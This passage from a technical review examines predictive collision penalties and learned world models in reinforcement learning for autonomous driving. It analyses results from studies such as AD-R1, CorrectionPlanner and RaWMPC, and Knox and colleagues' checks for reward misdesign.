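The last column is what remains after subtracting successes and collisions, and probably consists mostly of drives that ran out of time. The distance term prevented nearly as many collisions as TTC but left over four times as many drives unfinished, possibly because it penalises a small gap even when the gap is growing, which encourages the car to hang back. Safety Potential left twice as many drives unfinished as TTC, but it prevented so many more collisions that more drives still succeeded. The predictive term evidently didn't make the car freeze at this penalty size and in this traffic.

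All the rates are multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which is consistent with 400 test drives per agent. If so, the agent with Safety Potential had 12 collisions and the one with TTC had 41. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in the test drives, though chance in training could have contributed.

The result also depends on how well each penalty was tuned. A TTC term could perform worse than Safety Potential only because its weight or threshold was too low. The fairest test would try several weights for each term and compare collisions at the same success rate.

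The 3% collision rate comes from the reward alone. Adding a lightweight reactive guard while the trained agent drives lowers collisions to below 1% without reducing success. The reward therefore accounts for the difference between 10.25% and 3%, and the guard for a further two points or so. A guard would probably help the TTC agent too, perhaps by more, since it has more collisions to prevent.

### Worst-case risk at intersections

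In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested a different risk term at intersections without traffic lights. They wanted to stop an agent stuck behind an obstacle from crashing into it to avoid further penalties for waiting.

Their term has two equally weighted parts. One penalises the agent for coming closer to another road user than a fixed clearance, set at 2 m lengthways and 0.5 m sideways. The other depends on speed and borrows from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of minimum-distance rules developed by Intel's Mobileye. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the desired gap is

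gap = distance the ego vehicle needs to react and stop − distance the other car needs to stop

The formula assumes a worst case in which the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², while the ego vehicle accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 s and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If both start at 4 m/s, the ego vehicle needs about 5.7 m to stop and the other car needs 1 m, so the desired gap is 4.7 m. The penalty falls quickly as the gap grows beyond this distance.

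When two vehicles are on crossing paths, the second part uses TTC instead:

penalty = −log₁₀(TTC / 7 s), kept between 0 and 1

The penalty is zero at a TTC of 7 s, 0.30 at 3.5 s and the full 1 at 0.7 s or less. The TTC is again a worst case, in which both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can.

The penalty term is predictive only in the way that time-to-collision (TTC) is, because it includes no estimate of what a particular driver is about to do. The penalty is the same for a car about to give way as for one about to pull out, if both are in the same place at the same speed.

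The agent saw the road through a simulated camera and laser scanner. It learned by deep Q-learning at seven CARLA intersections, and the researchers then tested it at three others. Traffic density is the share of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles that were present. The first figure in each cell below is for a reward that already included a crash penalty, progress, driving style and comfort, and the second is for the same reward plus the risk term:

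| Traffic density | Collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Success (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 → 19.6 | 0.2 → 7.3 | 64.0 → 73.1 | 3.26 → 3.47 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 → 30.5 | 0.1 → 8.9 | 45.5 → 60.6 | 3.13 → 3.11 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 → 38.8 | 0.0 → 12.8 | 36.3 → 48.4 | 2.91 → 2.78 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. This matches the drop in percentage points, from 50.7% to 29.6%. The relative reduction is about 42%. Speed hardly changed, so the agent didn't avoid collisions just by driving very slowly.

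But it left the road much more often. On average, the share of drives that ended either in a collision or off the road fell by only 11.5 percentage points, so counting both as failures removes nearly half of the improvement. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. The penalty was always 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed, so a lighter penalty doesn't explain why the car left the road more often. The risk term is the more likely cause, because its penalty falls when the car moves sideways away from another car.

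All the agents trained for the same number of steps, but the paper contains no learning curves or repeated training runs, so it can't show whether the risk term speeds up learning. The researchers also didn't train an agent with an ordinary TTC penalty. Their worst-case version may be better, but these results only show that it beats having no risk term.

### A penalty that depends on how much of the motion collides

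Prediction is easier in parking, because most obstacles stand still. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a camera-based agent to park with soft actor-critic, the learning method that SMBPO also builds on. The agent also copied a rule-based planner's actions when the planner could find a path.

Each action is a speed and a steering angle. Equations of motion predict the car's path over the next half second, and the predictive penalty grows with the share of this path that is in collision. If 80% of the path is in collision, the penalty is four times as large as if 20% is. At constant speed, these shares correspond to contact after 0.1 s and 0.4 s, so the penalty is larger for a collision that would happen sooner.

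A second term, the soft collision reward, discourages the car from getting too close to obstacles even if it never touches them. Every position of the car gets a clearance score based on its distance to the nearest obstacle:

score = √(distance / 1 m), but never more than 1

soft collision reward = lowest score during the action − score at the start

If the car starts 0.64 m from a wall and moves to 0.25 m from it, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and the reward is −0.3. Because the score is the square root of the distance, the penalty per centimetre grows as the car nears the wall.

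This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the car doesn't regain lost points. The lowest score includes the starting position, so the car earns 0 rather than +0.3 for backing away from the wall, and loses another 0.3 on the next approach. This discourages needless shuffling, but it also penalises manoeuvres that a tight space requires. One test slot, in a mechanical car park, leaves only about 10 cm on either side of the car, which loses about 0.68 points even on a perfect entry from open space.

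To measure what each part contributed, Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn and tested each version on 200 simulated attempts:

| Version | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Timeouts (%) | Gear changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.5 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Without the predictive penalty | 77.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Without the soft collision reward | 73.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
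| Without the anchor reward | 76.5 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 12.3 |

The car receives the anchor reward for reaching a position from which the rule-based planner can finish parking. Although this reward does not directly concern safety, removing it increased collisions more than removing either safety term did, perhaps because an agent that has learned less about parking also collides more often.

The evidence for the predictive penalty is weak. Collision rates of 11.5% and 15.0% over 200 attempts amount to 23 and 30 collisions, and a difference of seven could easily be due to chance. So could the difference of ten for the soft collision reward. The study reports no learning curves and no results from retraining with other random seeds.

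Li and colleagues also don't say whether the version without the predictive penalty received a fixed crash penalty instead. The reward has no separate crash penalty, so that version may have had none. They introduced the predictive term because a fixed penalty treats mild and severe collisions alike, but the test doesn't show that scaling the penalty works better.

The choice of learning algorithm mattered far more. Replacing soft actor-critic with PPO, a widely used alternative, raised the collision rate from 11.5% to 34.5% with the same inputs, network and training strategy. How well a safety term appears to work may therefore depend on the algorithm used.

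### Why a distant collision can count for less

The predictive penalty in parking looks only half a second ahead. The predictor becomes less reliable over longer horizons, so there is a case for reducing the penalty as the horizon grows.

Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, do this for cars on a highway without lanes. Before each action, a car simulates many possible sequences of its own actions and favours those that turn out well. If a sequence ends in a collision after n steps, its penalty is

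penalty = −D / n

where D is a constant. A step lasts a quarter of a second, so a collision one second ahead costs a quarter of D, and one five seconds ahead costs a twentieth.

They do this because a collision many steps ahead in the simulation is less likely to happen in practice. The search assumes that the surrounding cars keep their speed and direction, which gets less plausible with every step. The ego vehicle also replans every quarter of a second, so it has many more chances to avoid a later collision than an imminent one.

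Ideally, a predicted collision would be weighted by its probability. If the forecast had a 10% chance of going wrong at each step, a collision predicted ten steps ahead would have about a 35% chance of occurring. The formula divides by ten, giving it a weight of 10%. The formula is therefore a rule of thumb, but it does reduce the penalty for less likely collisions, whereas Baheri's algorithm gives an unlikely future the full penalty.

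The rule is less suitable when a distant collision is nearly certain. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue and can brake at 5 m/s², the hardest braking in the study. It needs 90 m to stop, a distance it covers in three seconds at its current speed. At the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash, the predicted collision is therefore 12 steps away and the penalty is only D/12. D then has to be 12 times as large as it would without the division. Too small a penalty is less dangerous in the tree search, because a sequence that ends in a collision also loses its reward for speed, and a separate term penalises unsafe gaps. Weighting the penalty by the predictor's own confidence would avoid the problem more directly, if that confidence were accurate.

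When a collision happens, *UMBRELLA* (2021) also penalises the nine steps before it, on a linear scale. This avoids false alarms because the penalty follows an actual collision, but some of those steps may have been sensible attempts to avoid the crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a whole 3.2-second stretch of driving a score of −5 if it contains a collision, regardless of when the collision happens.

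Peridis and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds on a simulated 500 m highway, with 5,400, 9,400 or 12,000 vehicles an hour. Cars that also took account of vehicles behind them avoided all collisions at every traffic level once the search ran 500 simulations per decision. With only 30 or 50 simulations, they were slightly faster but crashed more. The study didn't test a flat penalty, so the good results can't be attributed to dividing the penalty by n.

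These cars also plan throughout the drive, while an agent trained with a predictive penalty may have to drive without a predictor after training. Peridis and colleagues trained a network to copy the search's decisions. Once the search had enough simulations, the network on its own did consistently worse than the search. This network learned by imitation rather than from a penalty, but the result suggests that a policy may not learn everything the lookahead provides.

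### Information or penalty

A predictive penalty gives the agent information about danger and a reason to avoid it. Researchers can test which of these helps by providing the information without the penalty.

*Risk-aware controller for autonomous vehicles using model-based collision prediction and reinforcement learning* (2023) comes close to this. Its collision predictor combines vehicle dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. The policy receives the collision prediction as part of its state. This lowered average collision rates by 15% and made the car more robust when others braked hard. The agent was also safer and faster than the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead.

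Candela Garza's doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *Risk-aware and robust decision making for autonomous vehicles with reinforcement learning*, describes this method alongside one that puts a risk index in the reward. In the second method, several self-driving cars learn together to let an emergency vehicle through. Overall collision rates fell by 45%, and the emergency vehicle's speed rose by up to 34%. The two experiments involve different tasks and different numbers of learning agents, so their results don't show that a penalty is three times as effective as an input.

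The roundabout results also separate the two effects. The TTC agent and the Safety Potential agent both had a reward term for danger, but the terms were based on different measures of it. Adding the TTC term lowered the collision rate by 11.5 points, and replacing it with the path forecast lowered the rate by another 7.25. Assuming both terms had suitable weights, most of the benefit came from adding a TTC-based safety term, and a smaller but still large part came from the better forecast.

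A complete test would train four agents in the same traffic: one without the forecast, one with it as an input, one with it as a penalty and one with both. It would also have to track their performance throughout training, because final collision rates alone can't distinguish faster learning from a changed objective. If the agent with only the input eventually caught up with the one that had both, the penalty would have sped up learning without improving the final policy. If it never caught up, the penalty might have changed the agent's objective, for example by favouring longer waits.

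### What one simulator cannot show

Agents in the same simulator meet the same kind of traffic, and simulated drivers are often easier to predict than people. A forecast that suits the rules that control simulated traffic will make the penalty based on it look better than it would on a real road.

Suk and colleagues made the other vehicles ignore traffic lights and their surroundings more often. At the most aggressive setting, their car's average time without an accident fell from 2,495 steps to 1,886. A version that followed the RSS rules improved from 2,115 to 2,594, though it reached fewer than half as many destinations. Which method was safer therefore depended on how the simulated drivers behaved.

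The parking study shows how far simulated success can be from real success. Li and colleagues trained versions of their agent on images from three kinds of simulator, keeping the car's motion model and the training method as similar as possible. They then tried each on a real car in 20 standard parking attempts:

| Source of the training images | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the real car (%) |
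|---|---|---|
| CARLA's hand-built scenes | 79.5 | 0 |
| Surfaces reconstructed from scans of real car parks | 76.0 | 45 |
| Photorealistic reconstruction from the same scans | 82.5 | 70 |

In simulation, the three were within 6.5 points of each other, and the CARLA version came second. On the real car, the CARLA version never parked successfully. The camera images caused this failure, so a policy that receives distances and speeds directly might not fail in the same way. It would still have to cope with measurement errors and a car that doesn't respond exactly as the simulated one did.

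Li and colleagues also tested their main system on a real car in 100 parking attempts, 20 in each of five settings. It parked successfully in 71 and collided in 17. In the four standard car parks, the collision rate was 15%, compared with 11.5% in simulation. In the mechanical slot, the car parked in 11 of 20 attempts and took 89 seconds on average. They didn't test the real car without the predictive penalty, so it is unknown whether the penalty prevented any collisions there.

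## Learned world models as the source of the penalty

A hand-built simulator such as CARLA contains only the scenes and behaviour that its programmers put in. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene develops when the ego vehicle takes a given action. It can supply the predictions for a penalty without anyone programming the traffic. But the recordings come mostly from careful drivers and contain almost no crashes, so the model may be worst at predicting the events that the penalty depends on.

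*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019), an early example, used a world model to supply input to the policy, but not to produce the penalty. The agent was trained in CARLA for emergencies in which contact was at most 1.5 seconds away. One network compressed each camera view into 128 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next 128 from the current ones and the agent's action. The policy received both sets as input. The penalty came only from collisions that happened in the simulator.

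They tried two versions of that penalty. In one, the agent lost a point for every person involved in a collision. In the other, it lost an amount equal to the estimated risk of severe or fatal injury. For a pedestrian hit at v km/h, this was

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

which is about 0.015 at 30 km/h and 0.57 at 80 km/h. The trained policies had up to 60% fewer collisions than a car that only braked in a straight line, and the injury-based penalty worked best. The trained policies could also steer, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much the forecast helped.

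### Training on imagined futures

Later systems calculate the penalty from the world model's own predictions. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, start with a policy that has already learned to drive by imitating people. They then refine it in four steps:

1. The policy looks at a recorded scene and proposes a group of trajectories, which are planned paths for the next few seconds.
2. The world model predicts how the scene would develop after each one.
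3. A reward function scores each predicted future and penalises any contact in it.
4. The algorithm makes trajectories that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The world model represents the scene as a grid of cubes, 40 cm on each side, and labels each cube as road, vehicle, pedestrian, vegetation and so on. It predicts six grids, half a second apart. A collision occurs if the ego vehicle and another road user occupy the same cubes, and the penalty for each predicted grid is

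collision penalty = fixed amount for any contact + severity weight × overlap

The overlap is the number of cubes that both vehicles occupy, divided by the number that at least one of them occupies. The penalties for all six grids are added together, so the total for a collision is larger if the two vehicles keep overlapping.

The reward function gives collisions a weight of 20 and leaving the road a weight of 10, compared with 1 for progress and 0.5 for keeping to the speed limit. The formulas include no penalty for a near-miss with another road user, although the paper's introduction mentions safety buffers.

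In the fourth step, each trajectory receives an advantage, which determines how strongly the policy moves towards or away from it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead and the policy proposes four trajectories. Keeping speed earns 5 for progress but loses 20 for the collision. The other three are safe and earn between 2 and 4:

| Trajectory | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the penalty is 40 | Advantage if the model misses the collision |
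|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and hit the pedestrian | −15 | −1.72 | −1.73 | +1.34 |
| Steer around the pedestrian | 4 | +0.70 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Brake gently | 3 | +0.57 | +0.58 | −0.45 |
| Brake hard | 2 | +0.45 | +0.52 | −1.34 |

Doubling the penalty hardly changes the dangerous trajectory's advantage, because the distance between its reward and the group average grows by a factor of about 2.1, and so does the standard deviation. The penalty's size therefore matters much less here than in Q-learning, provided it outweighs the reward for progress. A larger penalty mainly shrinks the differences between the safe trajectories' advantages.

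Comparing trajectories within a group also cancels any penalty they all share equally. This prevents harm when the model wrongly predicts the same collision for every trajectory, but it means the policy learns nothing about avoiding collisions from a scene where all the trajectories really do lead to equally bad ones.

The whole trajectory counts as one decision, so training doesn't have to propagate the penalty back through a chain of Q-values. A second training term keeps the policy close to the driving it originally imitated. After training, the refined policy drives without the world model.

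Carmakers are working on similar methods. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) describes a driving policy that continues its training inside a world model, which returns the next state and a reward. The paper reports improvements in safety and efficiency.

### Optimistic bias

The last column of the table shows what happens if the world model fails to predict the collision. Keeping speed then looks like the best option because it makes the most progress, so the algorithm trains the policy to keep driving towards the pedestrian.

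Yan and colleagues found that ordinary world models make this kind of mistake, which they call optimistic bias. When they gave such models a trajectory aimed at a pedestrian, the pedestrian might vanish from the predicted scene. When a trajectory led onto a lawn, the grass might turn into asphalt.

They attribute the bias to training data that consist almost entirely of safe driving. In these recordings, a closing gap nearly always opens again because somebody brakes or steers away. A model trained on them therefore tends to predict a safe ending to a dangerous scene, even if the trajectory it was given makes a crash unavoidable.

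This is more serious than a missed hazard in the highway studies, where the simulator still penalised the agent for crashing. An agent that trains only on imagined futures never experiences the crash that would correct the mistake.

### Adding failures to the training data

To reduce the bias, Yan and colleagues created artificial failures from nuScenes, a set of annotated recordings of real driving. They picked a target in each scene, which could be a point just off the road, a solid object such as a building, or the place where another road user would be if it kept its speed. They then bent the ego vehicle's path towards the target:

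new position = (1 − γ) × position if the car had carried on + γ × position on a straight course to the target

The weight γ is (k/K)² at step k of K. Over six steps it rises from 3% to 11%, 25%, 44%, 69% and 100%, so the car drifts into the hazard instead of turning sharply. Finally, the recorded scene was shifted to show how it would look from the new path.

In this procedure, all the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so nobody brakes or moves aside for the ego vehicle. A collision has no physical effect on either vehicle. The model could therefore learn to predict collisions where a real driver would make room, such as in a merge. Yan and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

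The procedure produced 1,800 training clips. Of these, 40% show collisions with other road users, 30% show collisions with fixed objects, and 30% show the car leaving the road. According to the supplement to *AD-R1*, 80% of the samples drawn while training the world model were real and 20% were synthetic. These percentages are not the relative sizes of the two datasets.

The share of synthetic data clearly affected the refined policy's driving score, which was 88.2 at 10%, 89.8 at 20% and 87.4 at 50%. The model with 50% was slightly better at predicting failures but worse at predicting the rest of the scene.

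Yan and colleagues also made two changes to the model. The first makes it focus on the area along the planned path, so it is less likely to ignore an obstacle there. The second penalises it during training if the predicted ego vehicle strays from its given trajectory. Without this training penalty, the model can avoid a predicted crash by moving the ego vehicle out of the way.

The new model scored 45.9 out of 100 on 450 other synthetic failures, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary world model it was based on. The score measures how well the predicted objects near the ego vehicle's path matched the true ones. The test clips came from the same procedure as the training clips, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on real crashes.

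*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (November 2026) trains the policy directly by pushing it away from unsafe trajectories chosen for each scene.

### What refinement changed on NAVSIM

Yan and colleagues tested their policies on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The policy plans the next four seconds, and the benchmark checks the plan against what the other road users did in the recording. They don't react to the ego vehicle. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the formula for the driving score:

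score = no collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two factors multiply everything else, so a plan that fails on either of them loses most or all of its score, however much progress it makes. The results below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100, for a policy called DiffusionDrive:

| Version of the policy | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Before refinement | 88.1 |
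| Refined with an ordinary world model | 85.3 |
| With synthetic failures added | 89.1 |
| With the changes to the model as well | 89.3 |
| With the detailed reward function as well | 89.8 |

Refinement with an ordinary world model made the policy worse than no refinement, and adding synthetic failures more than reversed the decline. This fits the explanation based on optimistic bias, but the paper doesn't break down the score of 85.3, so it is unknown whether that policy had more collisions or was worse in some other way.

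It does break down the final gain:

| Component | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Staying on the road | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| TTC | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Progress | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| Comfort | 100 | 100 |
| Driving score | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The no-collision rate rose by only 0.3 points, and the TTC score did not improve. Putting the averages into the formula suggests that about a tenth of the gain came from fewer collisions, and the rest came almost equally from staying on the road and making more progress. This split is rough because NAVSIM scores each scene separately, but it doesn't support the paper's claim of a drastic reduction in safety violations.

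The *AD-R1* supplement also reports a test that removed parts of the reward. The full reward lowered the collision rate from 1.8% to 1.6%. Without the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and low headroom, the collision rate was again 1.8% and the driving score was 88.5. The penalties therefore seem to matter for the score, but the test can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty because all three were removed together. Removing the reward for a smooth road surface also returned the collision rate to 1.8%, which suggests that a difference of 0.2 points may not mean much.

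Removing the rewards for progress and speed had by far the largest effect. The driving score fell to 76.8 and the collision rate rose to 2.0%, so a policy trained mainly on penalties was neither useful nor safer.

The results were better for a second policy, ReCogDrive. Its score rose from 86.5 to 91.9, its no-collision rate from 98.1 to 98.7 and its TTC score from 94.2 to 94.8. But ReCogDrive had already reached 90.8 with reinforcement learning that didn't use a learned world model, so the world model's advantage over that method was 1.1 points.

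### Predicting real crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, November 2026) tested world models on real accidents. "Survivorship bias" here refers to the same problem as optimistic bias. Driving recordings contain dangerous situations, but almost all of them ended safely.

The researchers used dashcam videos of 100 crashes involving the car with the camera. They gave each model a single frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, but not the movements of other road users. The model then generated a video of what happened next. The researchers watched the generated videos without knowing which model had made them and recorded whether each one showed a collision.

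They tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, and their own "neutral world model", which had trained on accident videos as well as routine driving:

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predicted half a second before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False alarms on crash-free clips from the same video collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False alarms on routine nuScenes clips | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

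Half a second before impact, the other vehicle is usually close and in plain view, so the difficulty of long-range prediction can't explain why Vista and GEM missed so many crashes. In most of their failures, either the ego vehicle left its given path, or the gap stopped closing because the two vehicles moved at similar speeds or the scene froze. These two errors occurred in nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In other videos, the other road user swerved away or vanished.

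The neutral model learned from 6,194 crash clips. After the researchers repeated some clips to balance the types of manoeuvre, crashes made up 41% of the training samples, about twice the share of synthetic failures in AD-R1. The training also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture containing other road users. Road users often appear small, so a model can get their movements wrong and still produce a video that is convincing overall.

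The comparison favours the neutral model, because its training videos came from the same collection as the test crashes. The crash-free clips from that collection help to rule out the simplest explanation, that the model predicts a crash for any footage of this type. But the neutral model also differs from Vista and GEM in design, so a fairer test of the data's effect would train the same model with and without the accident videos.

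The false-alarm rate of 8% comes from only four of 50 clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for a penalty. Suppose 1% of the trajectories a policy proposes would lead to a crash. Out of 10,000 trajectories, a model with these rates would detect 86 of the 100 crashes but also raise 792 false alarms, about nine for each crash detected. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in routine driving, it would raise 99, or about one for each crash detected.

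A warning half a second before impact is also too late for most purposes, because braking at 4 m/s² would slow the car by only 2 m/s in that time. To help a policy avoid a crash, the model has to predict it earlier, but Vista and GEM detected even fewer crashes one or two seconds before impact.

### Choosing actions with a world model

The Wisconsin study selects actions and does not train a policy. Its world model generates a video for each candidate trajectory, a reward function scores the videos, and the system picks the trajectory with the highest score. The results therefore show whether the predictions are good enough to compare actions, but not what an agent would learn if the predictions were used as penalties.

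The reward has the same form as the NAVSIM score. It treats any approach to within 0.5 m as a collision and any approach to within 1 m as a warning:

reward = safety × (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

TTC is the time until the first warning, divided by four seconds. The safety factor is 1 if the car stays at least 0.5 m away from everyone else. Otherwise, it is half the time until the predicted collision, divided by four seconds. Suppose progress and comfort are perfect, and the car comes within 0.8 m of a cyclist after two seconds. TTC is then 0.5 and the reward is about 0.79. If the car instead comes within 0.5 m then, the safety factor is 0.25 and the reward drops to about 0.20. The reward therefore penalises near-misses, but much less than predicted collisions.

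The researchers tried this on 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one of their plans was good. Always following the same policy would have scored between 45 and 60. Using Vista's predictions to choose between the plans scored 63.7, using the neutral model's predictions scored 78.3, and always choosing the better plan would have scored 95.9.

They also tested the method on recordings from a real van. A safety driver drove it at low speed on a controlled route while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. There were six trials, some with snow on the ground and some in which the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers chose five moments before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was responding. At each one, the world model had to help choose between continuing and braking,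 and what the driver had done counted as correct:

| Stage | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (continuing is correct) | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (braking is correct) | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model's three errors all came at the last moment before the dummy moved, when the model chose to brake early. Vista often predicted that the dummy would stay at a constant distance even though the van was still moving towards it, so continuing looked safe.

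The model had no training data from the van, so this is some evidence that it works on new cameras and streets. But 60 moments from six staged crossings are a small sample, and the researchers picked them by hand. The model also never controlled the van. It takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for driving. Speed would matter less for training a policy, where the agent could wait for the penalty, but scoring 64 trajectories for one scene, as AD-R1 does for DiffusionDrive, would still take about 25 minutes on one processor.

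Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) took the unsafe examples for *ReSim* from the CARLA simulator. They trained a video model on real driving and on CARLA drives, some of which used random steering and speeds. They trained a second network to estimate reward from CARLA videos, where the simulator provides a score that falls with every collision or other infraction. They then used this network to score the video model's predictions for real scenes.

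Yang and colleagues also used the predictions to choose between two policies, on 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. Each policy alone scored about 47. Choosing with ReSim raised the score to 74.1, while a version without simulated data reached 69.7 and Vista reached 59.2. Averaging the two planned paths, which requires no predictions, scored 66.8, so relying on Vista's optimistic predictions was worse than using none. They left training agents inside their model to future work.

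### Penalty in training or check while driving

*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye et al., 2026) uses predicted collisions both to train a policy and to check its actions while it drives. Its world model predicts only the movements of road users, in half-second steps, and these road users can react to the ego vehicle. The world model stays fixed while the policy trains inside it. An imagined drive that contains a collision receives a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward is the policy's progress as a fraction of the human driver's, capped at 1. Every action in the drive receives the same reward, so the penalty for a collision doesn't fall mainly on the last action.

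While driving, a separate classifier checks whether each proposed action is likely to lead to a collision in the next few steps. If so, the policy proposes another action, taking the rejected ones into account. Guo and colleagues tested the training and the check separately:

| Version | Collisions, Waymo data (%) | Progress, Waymo data (%) | Collisions, nuPlan data (%) | Progress, nuPlan data (%) |
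|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 95.77 | 2.63 | 92.31 |
| Reinforcement learning, no check | 2.21 | 94.98 | 2.39 | 91.98 |
| Reinforcement learning and check | 1.68 | 94.23 | 2.04 | 91.49 |

Reinforcement learning with the collision penalty provided only about a fifth of the total reduction in collisions on the Waymo data, and about two-fifths on nuPlan. The rest came from adding the check, which worked well only with a policy trained to make corrections. With a policy trained by imitation alone, the check hardly reduced collisions.

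The classifier's threshold shows how much progress false alarms can cost. These are the Waymo results when the policy could make up to five corrections per step:

| Threshold | Alarms that were correct | Collisions detected | Collision rate (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 1.47 | 77.50 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 1.68 | 94.23 |
| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 2.00 | 94.68 |

At the lowest threshold, about four in five alarms were false. Compared with the middle setting, the policy avoided about two more collisions per thousand drives but lost nearly 17 points of progress. At the highest threshold, the first warning came about a second before the collision, which often left too little time to correct the action. The false alarms occurred in a check that runs while the car is driving. False alarms used as penalties in training might be harder to undo, because the engineer could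 not just raise the threshold afterwards.

Sun and colleagues deal with the shortage of crashes by making the agent drive badly on purpose. Their system, RaWMPC, learns its world model from the results of the agent's actions in CARLA. The agent first tries random actions. Later, it uses the model to rank action sequences by predicted danger, and by the end of training it picks from the most dangerous ones 30% of the time.

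Exploration worked better when it included dangerous choices. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, the full method achieved a benchmark driving score of 88.3, compared with 83.9 when the agent picked only random or safe-looking actions and 70.4 when all its actions were random. Recorded safe driving helped as a starting point, but only in small amounts. With total data fixed, the score was highest when 10% came from safe recordings and fell to 87.0 at 30%. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because the safe recordings replaced dangerous experience.

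The resulting model detects 99% of collisions with pedestrians, but only 52% of its pedestrian alarms are correct. For collisions with vehicles, it detects 84%, and 62% of the alarms are correct. Sun and colleagues consider this caution acceptable because a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable when the system compares several actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted danger. It is less clearly reasonable when the predictions are used as a training penalty, because nearly half of the penalties for hitting pedestrians would be based on false alarms.

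RaWMPC doesn't use predictions as penalties in this way. While driving, it predicts the results of ten candidate action sequences and picks the one with the best balance of progress and safety. Looking ten steps ahead worked best, with a score of 88.3, compared with 75.0 for five steps and 82.3 for fifteen. The score probably drops at fifteen steps because the model's errors build up.

Sun and colleagues also compared RaWMPC with a policy trained by reinforcement learning using the learned world model. The policy scored 73.6 and completed 52% of the routes, while RaWMPC scored 88.3 and completed 70%. The paper gives few details of how they trained the policy or tuned its reward, so a better version might have come closer. The result agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that their policy avoided more collisions when it could still check its actions while driving.

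## What reviews and reward comparisons show about distorted driving

The penalty for a predicted near-miss is one term in the reward, alongside terms for speed, progress and comfort, whether the prediction comes from a world model or a simple formula. Together, these terms can encourage bad driving even if every prediction is correct. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the studies in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for information missing from the papers.

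### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks, most of which need only the reward function and a description of the task. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage particular behaviour instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 arguably did |
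| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only a reasonable crash risk? | None of 9 did |
| Can the agent collect reward through a loophole? | No blatant cases |
| Does it leave out outcomes that matter? | No count given |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the researchers adjust it until the agent drove well? | All 8 who described their process did |
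| Does the paper describe the task fully? | 1 of 10 did |

The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Most people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car a higher total. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. As Knox and colleagues read it, the reward in the original 2017 CARLA study subtracts 0.00002 points for a completely destructive collision and adds 1 point for each metre of progress. Under that reward, a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores about 501, and a parked car scores 0.

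The seventh check concerns trial and error. If researchers keep adjusting a reward until their agent drives well, the reward may suit only the learning algorithm and training length they used.

### The crash risk that a reward accepts

The third check asks how likely a crash must be before the reward favours staying put. In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained an agent to cross an intersection within 20 seconds. It lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and earned 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds:

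| Outcome | Time (s) | Points for time | Points for outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 20 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
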